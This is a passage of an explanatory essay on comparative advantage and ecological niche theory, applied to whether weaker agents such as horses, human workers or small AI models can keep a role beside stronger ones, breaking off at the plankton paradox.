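# Can less capable agents keep a role beside stronger ones? Comparative advantage, ecological niches and advanced AI

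## What it means for a weaker agent to keep a role

The economic principle of comparative advantage and the biological concept of the ecological niche both bear on whether an agent that is worse than its rival at everything can still have a useful and lasting place beside it. The agent may be a worker whose employer has bought a machine, an animal species whose territory a stronger species has entered, a person working alongside an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or a small AI model offered next to a larger one.

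Tractors gradually took over the work of horses on American farms. The number of horses and mules on these farms fell from a peak of 26.7 million in 1918 to under 3 million by 1960 (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001, *Reshaping the Landscape*). The gasoline tractors of the 1900s were huge machines that could plough, harrow and drive belts, but they could not cultivate a field with a crop already growing in it, so a farmer who bought one still needed horses. A general-purpose tractor that could work between the rows appeared in 1924. Rubber tyres, which one manufacturer introduced on its new models in 1932, made tractors useful for hauling as well. By the early 1940s, most farms no longer needed horses.

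An *agent* here is anything that does work and needs resources to keep doing it, such as a horse, a person, a tractor or an AI model. A *task* is a single kind of work with a measurable result, such as ploughing an acre or answering a customer's letter. One agent is stronger than another if it produces more per hour, or per unit of some other resource, at every task in question.

### Two meanings of "less capable"

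Capability is made up of many skills, and a single score hides most of the differences between them. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing an AI system and a sample of people on the same ten cognitive faculties and showing the comparison as a profile. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.) The paper describes three hypothetical systems. The first has serious weaknesses compared with people, the second scores above the median person on all ten faculties, and the third reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. A person who is worse than the first system on average might still be well ahead of it on some faculties, but almost everyone would be worse than the third system on every faculty.

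Whether an agent is "worse on average" also depends on how much each task counts. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* models organisations that choose AI systems by their results on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. Each organisation has its own mix of tasks, which can differ from the benchmark's. A system does worse in use than on the benchmark exactly when the tasks an organisation needs most are the ones the system handles worst. Systems with such uneven abilities are usually called "jagged". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) applied the word to that year's AI systems after assessing them across ten cognitive domains. Among other gaps, the systems could not keep learning, so they had to pick up the context afresh in every interaction.

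An agent that is worse only on average can keep a role by doing the tasks it is better at, as horses did in the corn rows in 1915. It is harder to explain how an agent that is worse at every task could keep one.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, distinguishes being better at everything from being better by the same factor at everything. Suppose an AI system does the work of ten software engineers. It is a *perfect substitute* for human labour, in the economist's sense, only if it also does the work of ten mechanics, ten piano teachers and ten economists. If it does the work of a thousand engineers but only two economists, it outperforms people at both jobs but is not a perfect substitute for them, because the number of people it can match differs between tasks.

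The gap between one AI system and another may be closer to uniform across capabilities. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight capabilities for each of several AI systems and found that their profiles had broadly the same shape at different overall levels. The systems tended to be strongest in language, social cognition and memory for facts, and weakest in planning actions and keeping track of objects. A small model may therefore be weaker than a large one by a roughly constant factor, though ability test scores do not measure output per hour.

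AI adds two complications to the hard case. First, the stronger agent may be able to learn whatever the weaker one still does distinctively well. Second, the stronger agent's owner can *copy* it, which means running more instances of the same model. A new instance needs no further training, whereas a second experienced mechanic takes a couple of decades to raise and train. The new instance does need chips and energy to supply its *compute*, the computing capacity that an AI system uses to do a piece of work.

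### Four questions about a role

Whether a weaker agent "keeps a role" can mean four things: whether anyone uses it, how much its work is worth, whether that covers its *upkeep* (what it takes to keep the agent in existence and working), and whether it is safe from removal by force or by law. The same agent can do well on some of these and badly on others at the same time.

*Learning (more) from horse employment history*, an essay on what the fate of horses implies for human workers, gives the example of a farmer who owns one horse and one tractor. In a day, the horse can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles (a ton-mile is one ton moved one mile), while the tractor can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The farmer has three acres to plough every day and hires out any spare capacity for haulage. If the tractor ploughs all three acres, it takes three-fifths of the day and has time left to haul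 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one acre, the tractor finishes the other two in two-fifths of the day and hauls 30. The farmer gains 10 ton-miles by using the horse, even though it is worse at both tasks.

At an illustrative price of 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse's day of work is worth a dollar. If its feed, stabling and care cost $1.20 a day, the farmer loses 20 cents a day by keeping it and would do better to sell it, even though it has useful work to do every day. If the daily cost fell to 80 cents, the farmer would gain 20 cents a day by keeping the horse, but a local law against working horses could still put it out of work.

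Use, on its own, is a low bar. In Csorba (1959), *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, a survey by the US Department of Agriculture shows about a third of American farms working a horse or mule on at least one day in 1956. About two-thirds of those farms did so on fewer than ten days in the year. AI models can linger in a similar way. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would withdraw its older model GPT-4o from the ChatGPT service, 0.1% of users were still choosing that model each day. (GPT-4o was perhaps not a pure instance of the hard case, since some paying users had told the company that they preferred its conversational style and warmth.)

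The value of work depends as much on the rival as on the worker. According to Olmstead and Rhode, a mature horse in 1925 sold for less than half its 1915 price, adjusted for inflation. Farm horses had, if anything, become heavier and stronger through selective breeding, but the price and quality of the alternative had changed.

Different kinds of agents need different upkeep. A person needs food and somewhere to live. In the early twentieth century, a mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year, besides what it grazed. An AI model needs hardware and energy, and a company that offers many models pays for each of them. The AI developer Anthropic says in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that it has to retire old models because the cost and complexity of keeping models available to the public rise roughly in proportion to their number.

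Whether a weaker agent keeps a role over the long run also depends on the cost of producing its successor. As tractors spread, the prices of horses and hay both fell, which kept the horses already on farms competitive for years. But breeders compared the price of a grown horse with the cost of raising a foal, and cut back sharply. By 1931 the Department of Agriculture estimated that they were producing only half of the 1 million horse colts and 300,000 mule colts needed each year to maintain the population. The working animals grew older. Someone on a farm in, say, 1928 could have thought that horses in general had kept their role, when only the existing horses had.

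AI models differ from horses on this point because storing a model costs far less than running it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the *weights* (the numbers that hold what a model has learned) of every model it releases publicly, for at least as long as the company exists. A stored model does no work and has no role, but its owner can start it again.

A weaker agent may also be kept for reasons other than its work. Many farmers held on to their old horses after buying a tractor, partly out of attachment. In 1940 only about 6 percent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, though the share had risen to nearly half by 1956, according to Csorba. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes a milder case. The company formally retired that model in January 2026 but left it available to paying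 subscribers, many of whom were fond of its character. People's living standards can depend even less on what their work earns. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* forecasts the value of human labour, but adds that people could enjoy a high quality of life even if their wages would no longer feed them. A wage below subsistence therefore means that the role fails to support the person, but the person may still have enough to eat.

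The remaining way for a weaker agent to lose its role is removal by force or law. Horse-drawn carriages survived in New York City as a tourist trade long after motor vehicles had replaced them as transport. *Mayor Mamdani signs NYC's carriage horse ban* (Quigley, 2026) reports that the trade was 160 years old and about 200 people drove or cared for the horses when the mayor signed the ban on 19 November 2026. *New York City to ban horse-drawn carriages in 2028* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the city council passed the bill by 40 votes to 7 in October, after an accident in Central Park killed an 18-year-old visitor. The carriages must be gone by June 2028. The drivers' union sued within minutes of the signing, arguing that the city could have regulated the trade more closely instead. The council acted on safety and the treatment of the animals, and nobody in the dispute proposed replacing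 the carriages with a cheaper vehicle. The ban will therefore remove even the horses that earned more than they cost to keep.

### What each theory promises

Two theories give some reason to hope that the weaker agent can keep a role in the hard case. An agent has a comparative advantage at a task when it gives up less of other output to do that task than its partner would. According to the theory of comparative advantage, two agents with different relative skills can produce more together by specialising and trading, even if one of them is worse at everything. The second theory concerns niches, where a niche is the set of conditions and resources that lets a species maintain its numbers. According to niche theory, competing species can persist together if the factors that limit them differ enough that each species can recover whenever it becomes rare.

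These promises answer different questions from the list above. Comparative advantage is about use and the gain it brings. A farmer can use it to decide which animal or machine to put on which field, but it does not account for the cost of hay. A niche includes upkeep by definition, since a population that cannot feed and replace itself is outside its niche. Niche theory, however, does not cover agreed exchange or wages, and it does not guarantee that anyone will find the weaker species useful.

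Markets also differ from ecosystems in that someone enforces the rules of trade. Each agent in a market owns certain things, including its own labour, and may refuse an offer and keep what it has. In an ecosystem, a stronger species may trade services with a weaker one, as some do, but it may also eat the weaker one, drive it off the feeding ground or use up the food first.

The horse does not fit neatly into either picture. Farmers, breeders and tractor dealers traded in a market where the horse was one of the goods, so it could not refuse a bad price or move to a county where hay was cheaper. An AI model is currently in much the same position, because a company decides whether to run it. A person selling an hour's work, however, is a party to the trade, with property and legal rights that a stronger party may not simply take, as long as a government enforces them.

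## Comparative advantage: why the weaker of two agents can gain from trade

The farmer who put a horse on one acre so that the tractor could haul more was applying a principle that the English economist David Ricardo published in 1817. In *On Foreign Trade*, a chapter of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, Ricardo imagined England and Portugal each wanting cloth and wine. The cloth would take 100 men working for a year in England and 90 in Portugal, while the wine would take 120 in England and 80 in Portugal. Portugal therefore had an *absolute advantage* in both goods, meaning that it could produce each with less labour.

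Ricardo concluded that Portugal should still buy its cloth from England. Portugal would trade wine made by 80 men for cloth that would take 90 of its own men to make, saving the labour of 10. England would trade cloth made by 100 men for wine that would take 120 of its own men to make, saving the labour of 20.

Textbooks usually treat Ricardo's four figures as the labour needed to make one unit of each good. Bernhofen and Brown (2018), in *Retrospectives*, argue that his text makes little sense on that reading. They take the figures as the labour needed to make the whole quantities traded, as in the sums above. According to *The Demystification of David Ricardo's Famous Four Numbers*, scholars accepted this correction after the economist Roy Ruffin stressed that it left the textbook theory intact. The textbook version, with its fixed output per hour, is easier to work with.

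### Designs and checks

Suppose a stronger agent can make 12 designs or do 6 checks in an hour, while a weaker one can make 1 design or do 2 checks. A design might be a drawing of a machine part, and a check might be a search of one drawing for errors.

The *opportunity cost* of a task is how much of its next best output an agent gives up by doing it. The stronger agent takes ten minutes to do a check, in which it could have made 2 designs. The weaker agent takes half an hour, in which it could have made only half a design. The weaker agent therefore takes three times as long per check but gives up a quarter as many designs, so it has the comparative advantage in checking and the stronger agent has it in designing.

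Both agents gain from trade at any rate between half a design and 2 designs per check. The table shows one hour of work by each agent at a rate of one design per check, when the stronger agent needs 2 checks.

| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent has | 8 designs, 2 checks | 10 designs, 2 checks |
| Weaker agent has | 1 design | 2 designs |
| Total | 9 designs, 2 checks | 12 designs, 2 checks |

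Without trade, the stronger agent spends 20 minutes checking and 40 minutes designing. With trade, it designs for the whole hour and gives the weaker agent 2 of its 12 designs in exchange for 2 checks. The stronger agent ends up with 2 more designs than without trade, and the weaker agent ends up with 1 more.

More generally, at a price of *p* designs per check, the stronger agent gains 2 − *p* designs on each check it buys, and the weaker agent gains *p* − ½ designs on each check it sells. These gains add up to 1½ designs per check at any price, so the price only affects how the two agents split that total.

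The same arithmetic works without buying or selling, as it did for the farmer, who kept the whole gain. *Framing Practicum*, an essay on spotting comparative advantage in unfamiliar places, applies it to the parts of a car. The designers might accept a cheaper, slightly noisier air conditioner, spend some of the saving on a quieter engine, and end up with a car that is both cheaper and quieter.

### What the argument assumes

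The argument for trade between the two agents has five premises: each has limited time, their opportunity costs differ, transaction costs are low, neither takes the other's goods by force, and both continue to exist.

If the stronger agent had unlimited time, it could do its own checks without producing fewer designs, so it would have no reason to buy them from the weaker agent. According to a May 2026 Econlib essay on AI and jobs, people are limited by time and AI systems by compute. The owner of an AI system can loosen the compute limit by paying to run more copies.

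Ricardo relied on a similar limit. He thought that if English capital and labour could move freely, England's capitalists and the consumers of both countries would benefit from making both the wine and the cloth in Portugal. In his account, the English cloth trade was safe because investors worried about the security of capital abroad and disliked leaving home, feelings he said he "should be sorry to see weakened". *The Ricardian Model* (Deardorff, 2007) explicitly assumes that each country has a fixed supply of labour, which can change industries but cannot cross the border. Once resources can move to wherever they produce most, total output may rise further, but the weaker partner can lose its role in production.

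The gain from trade comes entirely from the difference in the two agents' opportunity costs. Suppose the weaker agent could make 1 design or half a check in an hour, a twelfth of the stronger agent's output at both tasks. Either agent would then give up 2 designs to make a check, so no rate of exchange could benefit both. The weaker agent could still add a design an hour to the total, but it would do as well working alone. A small AI model would be in this position if it were worse than a large one by the same factor at every task.

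Everyday examples can obscure the condition that the stronger agent's lead must be larger at some tasks than at others. The Econlib essay describes a master weaver in Lancashire in the 1800s who does everything twice as fast as an apprentice, and better, yet leaves the apprentice to wind the bobbins. If the master were exactly twice as fast at both winding and weaving, neither would have a comparative advantage. But the essay adds that only a master could keep the loom going at the pace the merchant demanded, so the master's lead is larger at the loom than at the bobbins.

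A change in one partner's abilities can remove the difference in relative costs that makes trade worthwhile. Ricardo imagined England discovering a better way to make wine, so that making it at home became more profitable than importing it. Portugal would stop exporting wine, even though its own winemaking had not changed. After money had flowed between the countries and shifted their prices, Portugal would also stop importing cloth. If the improvement were large enough, he added, the two countries might switch roles, with England making all the wine and Portugal all the cloth.

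Trading costs reduce the two agents' combined gain of 1½ designs per check. If the stronger agent has to explain every check and correct the result, it loses one design for every five minutes this takes. Trade stops being worthwhile once supervision takes more than seven and a half minutes per check, even though the stronger agent would need ten minutes to do the check itself. In Deardorff's account of models with many goods, transport costs similarly keep countries from trading goods whose relative costs differ too little to cover the shipping. These costs can matter a great deal. Costinot and Donaldson (2017), in *Old Idea, New Insights*, estimated that American farm output in 1880 would have been worth 79% more if differences in crop prices between places had already narrowed to their 1920 level. That is about as much as the gain over the same period from better farming within each place.

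The weaker agent's share depends on the premise that rules out force. If the weaker agent can refuse a deal, it will not sell a check for less than half a design, because it would do better making designs for itself. If the stronger agent can take the checks or the weaker agent's tools, this minimum no longer holds. Total output might still rise, but it no longer follows that the weaker agent gains.

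The premise that the agents continue to exist is harder to notice because the textbook model treats the number of workers in each country as fixed, however low their wages. If the weaker agent cannot earn enough to support itself, or its owner retires it, the gain shown in the table ends.

### How much the weaker agent earns

At one design per check, the weaker agent earns 2 designs for an hour's work, while the stronger one produces 12. The stronger agent can give at most 2 designs per check without losing by the trade, and at that rate the weaker one earns 4 designs an hour. At half a design per check, the weaker agent earns 1 design an hour, the same as it would make alone. Its hourly income must therefore lie between a twelfth and a third of the stronger agent's output of designs. These fractions are the weaker agent's productivity relative to the stronger agent's, at designing and at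 checking respectively.

If the weaker agent were ten times worse at everything, it would produce a tenth of a design or a fifth of a check in an hour. It would still give up half a design for each check, so its comparative advantage and the range of prices that benefits both sides would not change. At one design per check, it would earn a fifth of a design an hour. The theorem applies equally to both versions of the agent because it depends on the ratios between outputs, but the agent's living depends on how much it earns.

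With many tasks, the weaker agent can always find some work, but its wage has to adjust to make this possible. Deardorff explains that with two countries, economists can rank goods by the ratio of the labour each country needs to make them. The two countries then export goods from opposite ends of the ranking. The dividing line depends on wages, because the lower a country's wage is relative to its partner's, the more goods it can make at a lower cost. In a version with many countries by the economists Jonathan Eaton and Samuel Kortum, a country that imports anything must also export something, because its wage will fall, if necessary, until other countries want to buy from it, and nothing in that adjustment keeps the wage above the cost of food.

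Comparative advantage does not determine how the gain is divided, as the Econlib essay notes, and Ricardo's four figures do not contain enough information to determine it. Costinot and Donaldson credit John Stuart Mill with working out the full answer in 1844, almost three decades after Ricardo. The division depends on the price, which depends on how much each side can supply and how much of each good people want. In Deardorff's two-country model, if each country makes only its own export and one country's workforce grows while everything else stays the same, the growing country loses and its partner benefits. Likewise, many new agents who were all best at checking would push down the price of checks, and the designers would benefit from the lower price.

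Unequal income also affects what an economy produces. DeLong's lecture slides, *Comparative Advantage*, describe a market as maximising a kind of social welfare that weights each person by their wealth, or even by the cube of their wealth. An economy can divide its work efficiently and still make mostly what its richer members want.

### When one partner is very large

In the table each agent does a single task, but a large partner often has to do both. Suppose there are a hundred stronger agents, each wanting 3 checks an hour, and only one weaker agent. The weaker agent can supply 2 of the 300 checks, so the stronger agents must do the other 298 themselves, giving up 2 designs for each. Any of them would give almost 2 designs for a check from the weaker agent, and if they bid against each other, the rate rises to 2 designs per check.

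Economists call this *incomplete specialisation*. In Deardorff's account, the smaller country makes only the good in which it has a comparative advantage, the larger country makes both, and relative prices are the same as they would be in the larger country without trade. The smaller country gets all the gain from trade, while the larger one neither gains nor loses. *External Scale Economies*, which adds the benefits of large-scale production to Ricardo's model, also predicts that larger countries will make a wider range of goods, as they do in trade data.

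The weaker agent in the example now earns 4 designs an hour, four times what it could make alone. So a much larger partner can be good for a weaker agent, provided that its buyers compete. However, the exchange rate between designs and checks now follows the stronger agents' trade-off between the two, and no longer depends on the weaker agent's own trade-off.

Suppose the stronger agents learn to do 12 checks an hour instead of 6, while their design rate stays at 12 an hour. They now give up 1 design for each check instead of 2, so the price of a check halves and the weaker agent's income falls from 4 designs an hour to 2, though it works as well as before. At 24 checks an hour, the price is half a design and the weaker agent gains nothing from trade. At 48, a stronger agent gives up 4 checks to make a design and the weaker one gives up only 2, so the weaker agent's comparative advantage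 moves to designing and it can sell a design for 4 checks. Its comparative advantage disappears only when the trade-offs match, but its income measured in designs has fallen to 1 an hour and stays there.

### Tests on countries

Economists have tested the theory mainly on countries, which continue to exist however little their exports earn. Testing it is difficult because, as Costinot and Donaldson explain, it depends on how productive a country would be at making goods it does not make, such as wine in England, and nobody can observe that. In earlier work with Ivana Komunjer, they found that a 1% difference in relative productivity goes with a 6.5% difference in relative exports, but they had to assume a particular mathematical form for the productivities they could not observe.

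Bernhofen and Brown (2004), in *A Direct Test of the Theory of Comparative Advantage*, avoided the problem by studying Japan, which opened suddenly to foreign trade in the 1860s. Japan had to make everything itself while it was closed, so its prices from then show what each good cost it relative to others. As Bernhofen (2005) explains in *The Empirics of Comparative Advantage*, the researchers averaged Japanese prices from 1851 to 1853. For each year from 1868 to 1875, they multiplied Japan's net imports of each good (imports minus exports) by its old price and added the results. A positive total means that Japan was, on the whole, importing goods that had been expensive at home and exporting goods that had been cheap.

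The same calculation works for the weaker agent in the table. It imports 2 designs and exports 2 checks. It gives up half a design to do each check, so its net gain is 2 − 1 = 1 design.

Japan's total was positive in all eight years. If positive and negative totals were equally likely, eight positives in a row would occur once in 256 tries, so Bernhofen rejects chance with 99.6% confidence. This is probably too confident, since one year's trade tends to resemble the next and the eight results are therefore not independent. The test also uses prices from the 1850s in place of the prices Japan would have had in the 1870s without trade. That is reasonable if Japan's economy had grown evenly in between, or had improved mostly at making what it exported, and the researchers argue that it had. The prediction applies to the whole basket of goods, so individual goods can be exceptions.

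Bernhofen and Brown (2005), in *An Empirical Assessment of the Comparative Advantage Gains from Trade*, estimated how much better off Japan would have been if it had already been trading in the early 1850s. The gains were fairly modest, at most 9% of GDP according to Bernhofen.

Costinot and Donaldson used farming as another way to estimate productivities that can't be observed directly. Agronomists at the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization use soil, climate and water conditions to predict how well a piece of land would grow each major crop, including crops nobody grows there. MIT News reported that the researchers took these predictions for 17 crops on 1.6 million plots in 55 countries, calculated what farmers should grow at prevailing prices if Ricardo was right, and compared this with each country's actual harvests. Their measure compares the logarithms of predicted and actual output,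 and a perfect match would score 1. The result was 0.212, with a margin of error of 0.057.

The relationship is clearly positive but far from perfect. Some of the shortfall may come from errors in the agronomists' predictions. The Harvard economist Pol Antràs pointed out that know-how and equipment also affect what farmers can grow, and that many things besides comparative advantage drive trade.

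## Ecological niches and competitive exclusion

Species can die out, unlike the countries in Ricardo's model. Ecologists use the idea of the *niche* to explain why some species persist beside a stronger competitor and others do not.

Ecologists have used the word "niche" in several ways. The American naturalist Joseph Grinnell, writing about a Californian bird in 1917, used it for the surroundings a species needs, such as a suitable climate, cover and food. Ten years later the English zoologist Charles Elton used it for an animal's place in its community, especially what it eats and what eats it. In 1957 G. Evelyn Hutchinson, an ecologist at Yale, defined it more exactly. He treated every condition or resource that affects a species, such as temperature or the size of its prey, as one axis of a graph. The niche is the region of the graph in which the species can maintain its numbers.

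Four species of tern on an island in the Black Sea had different niches in Elton's sense. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the Soviet biologist Georgy Gause wrote that they nested in a single colony and chased away predators together but fed in different places. One species fished in the open sea, another near the shore and a third in swampy shallows, while the fourth flew inland to catch locusts and lizards.

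Hutchinson also distinguished the *fundamental niche*, all the conditions a species could live in without competitors, from the *realised niche*, the part it still occupies when competitors are present. Gause describes pairs of plants that could each grow on several kinds of soil when alone. When they grew together, each displaced the other on some of those soils, so each had a realised niche smaller than its fundamental niche. A weaker species survives if the stronger one leaves it enough of its fundamental niche to live on.

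### Gause's experiments

Gause grew baker's yeast and a slower-growing yeast, *Schizosaccharomyces kephir*, in test tubes of sugary liquid with almost no air. Growth stopped while there was still plenty of sugar, because the alcohol the yeast produced killed the young buds. Grown alone, the baker's yeast reached a volume of 13 units and the slower yeast 5.8. In mixed tubes, each unit of the slower yeast limited the baker's yeast's growth as much as 3.15 units of baker's yeast would have, in large part because the slower yeast made 2.2 times as much alcohol for its volume. With more air, the figure of 3.15 fell to 1.25, which matched the ratio of the two yeasts' alcohol production.

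Neither yeast died out, but Gause followed these tubes only until growth stopped. To find out what happens afterwards, he used *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism that eats bacteria. He put 20 *Paramecium aurelia* and 20 of the larger *P. caudatum* in a small tube of salt solution. Each day he gave them a fresh ration of bacteria and removed a tenth of the liquid to count the cells in it.

Each species grew to a fairly steady level when alone in a tube. In the mixed tubes, the two species were using all the food by about the eighth day, and from then on *P. aurelia* gradually replaced *P. caudatum*. Gause repeated the experiment with less food and a more suitable solution. The new ration could support either 105 units of *P. aurelia* or 64 of *P. caudatum* by volume, so a unit of *P. caudatum* needed 1.64 times as much food. On the fifth day there were about 65 units of *P. aurelia* and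 25 of *P. caudatum*, which together ate as much as 106 units of *P. aurelia*. With all the food in use, one species could then grow only if the other shrank. Gause removed a tenth of both each day for counting, *P. aurelia* grew back faster, and *P. caudatum* eventually disappeared.

A third organism, *Stylonychia pustulata*, lost to both kinds of *Paramecium*. However, Macmillan's *Resource partitioning allows species to coexist despite overlapping use of limiting resources* describes an experiment in which *P. caudatum* survived alongside *P. bursaria* in tubes containing both bacteria and yeast. *P. bursaria* ate the yeast, whereas *P. aurelia* had competed with *P. caudatum* for the bacteria.

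Which species was stronger also depended on the conditions. The bacterium Gause used as food produced waste that held back *P. caudatum*. In later work without that bacterium, he and two colleagues found that *P. caudatum* multiplied faster than *P. aurelia* but tolerated waste less well. Either species could therefore have the advantage, depending on whether quick feeding or tolerance of waste mattered more.

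### Hardin's principle

The American biologist Garrett Hardin (1960), in *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, summarized the general idea as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." He argued that if two populations that do not interbreed occupy exactly the same niche in the same territory, and one multiplies even slightly faster than the other, the faster one will eventually replace the slower one completely. Hardin thought that the last condition always holds in practice, since no two species are ever exactly equal.

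He illustrated this with an odd savings bank that pays one of its two depositors 2% interest and the other 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank takes one million from them in proportion to their balances. The depositor with the higher rate ends up with all the money.

The principle does not specify how long exclusion takes. If the two depositors began with equal savings, the slower-growing account would take about 47,000 years to fall to 1% of their combined savings. That is brief on the geological timescale Hardin had in mind, but it means that an agent only slightly worse than its rival could keep its place for a very long time without having a niche of its own.

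Hardin also stated the principle in reverse, that species must differ ecologically to coexist. This leaves open how large the difference must be and whether a much weaker competitor needs a larger one.

### Whether a rare species can grow

Ecologists usually approach the question through equations that Alfred Lotka in the United States and Vito Volterra in Italy worked out independently. For two competing species they are:

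dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(K₁ − N₁ − αN₂)/K₁

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(K₂ − N₂ − βN₁)/K₂

N₁ is the number of individuals of species 1, and the left side of the first equation is the rate at which that number changes. r₁ is the growth rate per individual when there is plenty of room, and K₁ is the number of individuals the habitat can support when species 1 is alone. The coefficient α measures competition from species 2, each individual of which takes up as much of species 1's room as α individuals of species 1. The second equation works the same way, with β for the effect of species 1 on species 2.

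Suppose species 1 fills the habitat, so that N₁ equals K₁, and a few individuals of species 2 arrive. There are too few of them to compete with each other, so their number grows if K₂ is greater than βK₁. Likewise, species 1 can grow from small numbers in a habitat full of species 2 if K₁ is greater than αK₂. If both conditions hold, each species recovers whenever it becomes rare, and ecologists call this stable *coexistence*. If only one species can grow from small numbers, it excludes the other. If neither can, whichever species is established first keeps the other out.

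For example, if the habitat can support 100 of the stronger species or 80 of the weaker one, and α and β are both 0.5, the two species coexist. The weaker species can grow from small numbers because 80 is more than half of 100, and the stronger one can because 100 is more than half of 80. The populations settle at 80 of the stronger species and 40 of the weaker. If α and β were both 0.9, the weaker species would need a K of more than 90 to survive, so with a K of 80 it would die out.

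This test leaves out growth rates, but they matter when something keeps removing individuals. Gause calculated his *Paramecium* coefficients from food use alone, and they give an exact tie, because *P. caudatum* has a K of 64 and 0.61 times *P. aurelia*'s 105 is also 64. Removing a tenth of the cells each day lowers the level at which each species settles alone, to about 56 for *P. caudatum* and 96 for the faster-growing *P. aurelia*. *P. caudatum* would then need a level above 0.61 × 96, or about 58, to persist alongside *P. aurelia*, and 56 is slightly too low. On these figures, *P. caudatum* died out because it replaced its losses too slowly, and it would have survived if Gause had not removed any cells.

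*Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* points out that the sign of a newcomer's growth rate is informative even where the equations describe the rest of the competition badly. However, that sign can still mislead. For instance, some species need others of their kind to find mates or defend themselves, so they can hold a territory in large numbers but cannot recover from small ones.

### How far behind a competitor can fall

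In *Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity*, the ecologist Peter Chesson distinguishes two kinds of mechanism that affect coexistence. *Equalising* mechanisms make competitors' overall abilities more alike, while *stabilising* mechanisms make individuals compete more with their own species than with others. Equalising mechanisms help, but species cannot coexist stably without stabilising ones.

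Chesson's condition for two species to coexist is

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ

where ρ (rho) is the overlap between their niches, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, and κ₁/κ₂ is the ratio of their overall competitive abilities. *Environmental context alters plant–soil feedback effects on plant coexistence* gives formulas for both quantities in terms of competition coefficients. In the notation used above, ρ = √(αβ) and κ₁/κ₂ = (K₁/K₂)√(β/α). When the two species affect each other equally, α and β are both equal to ρ, and the ratio of abilities is simply K₁/K₂.

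| Niche overlap (ρ) | The weaker species can be worse by a factor of up to | Number it must be able to exceed alone, if the stronger reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.05 | 95 |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 20 |

The figures in the last column assume equal effects. At complete overlap, coexistence would require the ratio to be both more than 1 and less than 1, which is impossible, so Hardin's principle is a special case of Chesson's condition. With no overlap, the weaker species can persist no matter how much worse it is, if it can live in the habitat at all.

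The less a competitor's needs overlap with its rival's, therefore, the larger the disadvantage it can survive. A species ten times worse than its rival would die out unless their niches overlapped by less than a tenth, whereas the weaker agent in the example of designs and checks could become ten times worse at everything and still gain from trade.

In 1967 the American ecologists Robert MacArthur and Richard Levins asked how similar two species could be and still live together, a limit now known as *limiting similarity*. Suppose two bird species eat seeds of different sizes, and each species' diet forms a bell curve of the same width. Models with a fluctuating environment suggest that their average seed sizes must differ by about one standard deviation of either diet. The usual formula then gives an overlap of about 0.78, so on Chesson's account one species could be at most 1.28 times worse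 than the other and still persist. At two standard deviations, the overlap falls to 0.37 and the weaker species could be up to 2.7 times worse. There is therefore no single minimum difference, because evenly matched species need less separation than uneven ones.

Researchers disagree about whether overlap or ability matters more in practice. Buche (2022), in *Niche differences not fitness differences explain predicted coexistence*, compared several ecological groups and found that differences between niches explained which species were predicted to coexist. By contrast, *Species interactions constrain adaptation and preserve ecological stability* found in an experiment with baker's yeast and a bacterium that differences in ability accounted for 48% of the variation in how strongly pairs of strains coexisted, and differences between niches for only 8.5%. The strains all came from the same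 two species, so perhaps their niches did not vary enough to have much effect. The two quantities are also hard to separate because the formulas for both contain α and β, so a change in either coefficient usually alters both quantities.

### Competing for a resource

The Lotka–Volterra equations leave out what the species are competing for. The American ecologist David Tilman included the resource in the model. In a simple version, each individual produces *aR* offspring a day, where *R* is the amount of the resource in the environment and *a* is a constant, and a fraction *d* of the population dies each day. The population holds steady when *aR* equals *d*, so the lowest resource level that can sustain it is *d*/*a*. Tilman called this level *R\** (pronounced "R star"). According to the R\* rule, when several species compete for one resource, the one with the lowest R\* excludes the rest.

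Suppose species A has an *a* of 0.5 and species B an *a* of 0.25, and a tenth of each population dies every day. Then A's R\* is 0.2 and B's is 0.4. If B has the habitat to itself, it eats the resource down to 0.4. If a few individuals of A then arrive, their population grows by 10% a day at first. As A becomes common, it brings the resource down to 0.2, and at that level B shrinks by 5% a day until it is gone.

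B could win without feeding any faster if its death rate were 4% a day instead of 10%. Its R\* would then be 0.16, and it would leave too little of the resource for A. An agent that produces less can therefore exclude a more productive one if it also needs less to replace its losses.

With two resources, two species can coexist if each has the lower R\* for a different resource. Suppose species A needs 1 unit of nitrogen and 4 of phosphorus in the water to maintain its numbers, while species B needs 3 of nitrogen and 2 of phosphorus. Both populations can hold steady at 3 units of nitrogen and 4 of phosphorus, where phosphorus limits A and nitrogen limits B.

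This balance is stable if each species also uses relatively more of the resource it is short of. When A becomes too common, it lowers the phosphorus level below 4, which makes A decline but does not harm B. The balance also depends on the supply of resources. If so much nitrogen flows in that its level never falls to 3, both species run short only of phosphorus, and B excludes A.

Now suppose B needs 3 units of nitrogen and 5 of phosphorus. That is three times as much nitrogen as A needs but only 1.25 times as much phosphorus, so B's disadvantage is smaller for phosphorus. An uneven disadvantage like this is enough for two agents to gain from trade. Under the R\* rule, however, A still excludes B, because A can live on less of both resources and will bring at least one of them below the level B needs. B can survive only if something besides these two resources limits A.

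Experiments with plankton have mostly supported the R\* rule. Fewer experiments have tested it on larger organisms, partly because it is hard to make only one resource scarce for them.

### The plankton paradox and the problem of testing

Open water seems to contain far more species than these rules allow. Hutchinson (1961), in *The Paradox of the Plankton*, asked how so many species of phytoplankton, the drifting algae at the bottom of the food chain, can live together. The water is fairly uniform, and the algae all compete for much the same materials. In summer, nutrients are so scarce that competition should be severe. If the exclusion principle applied, only one species should eventually remain.

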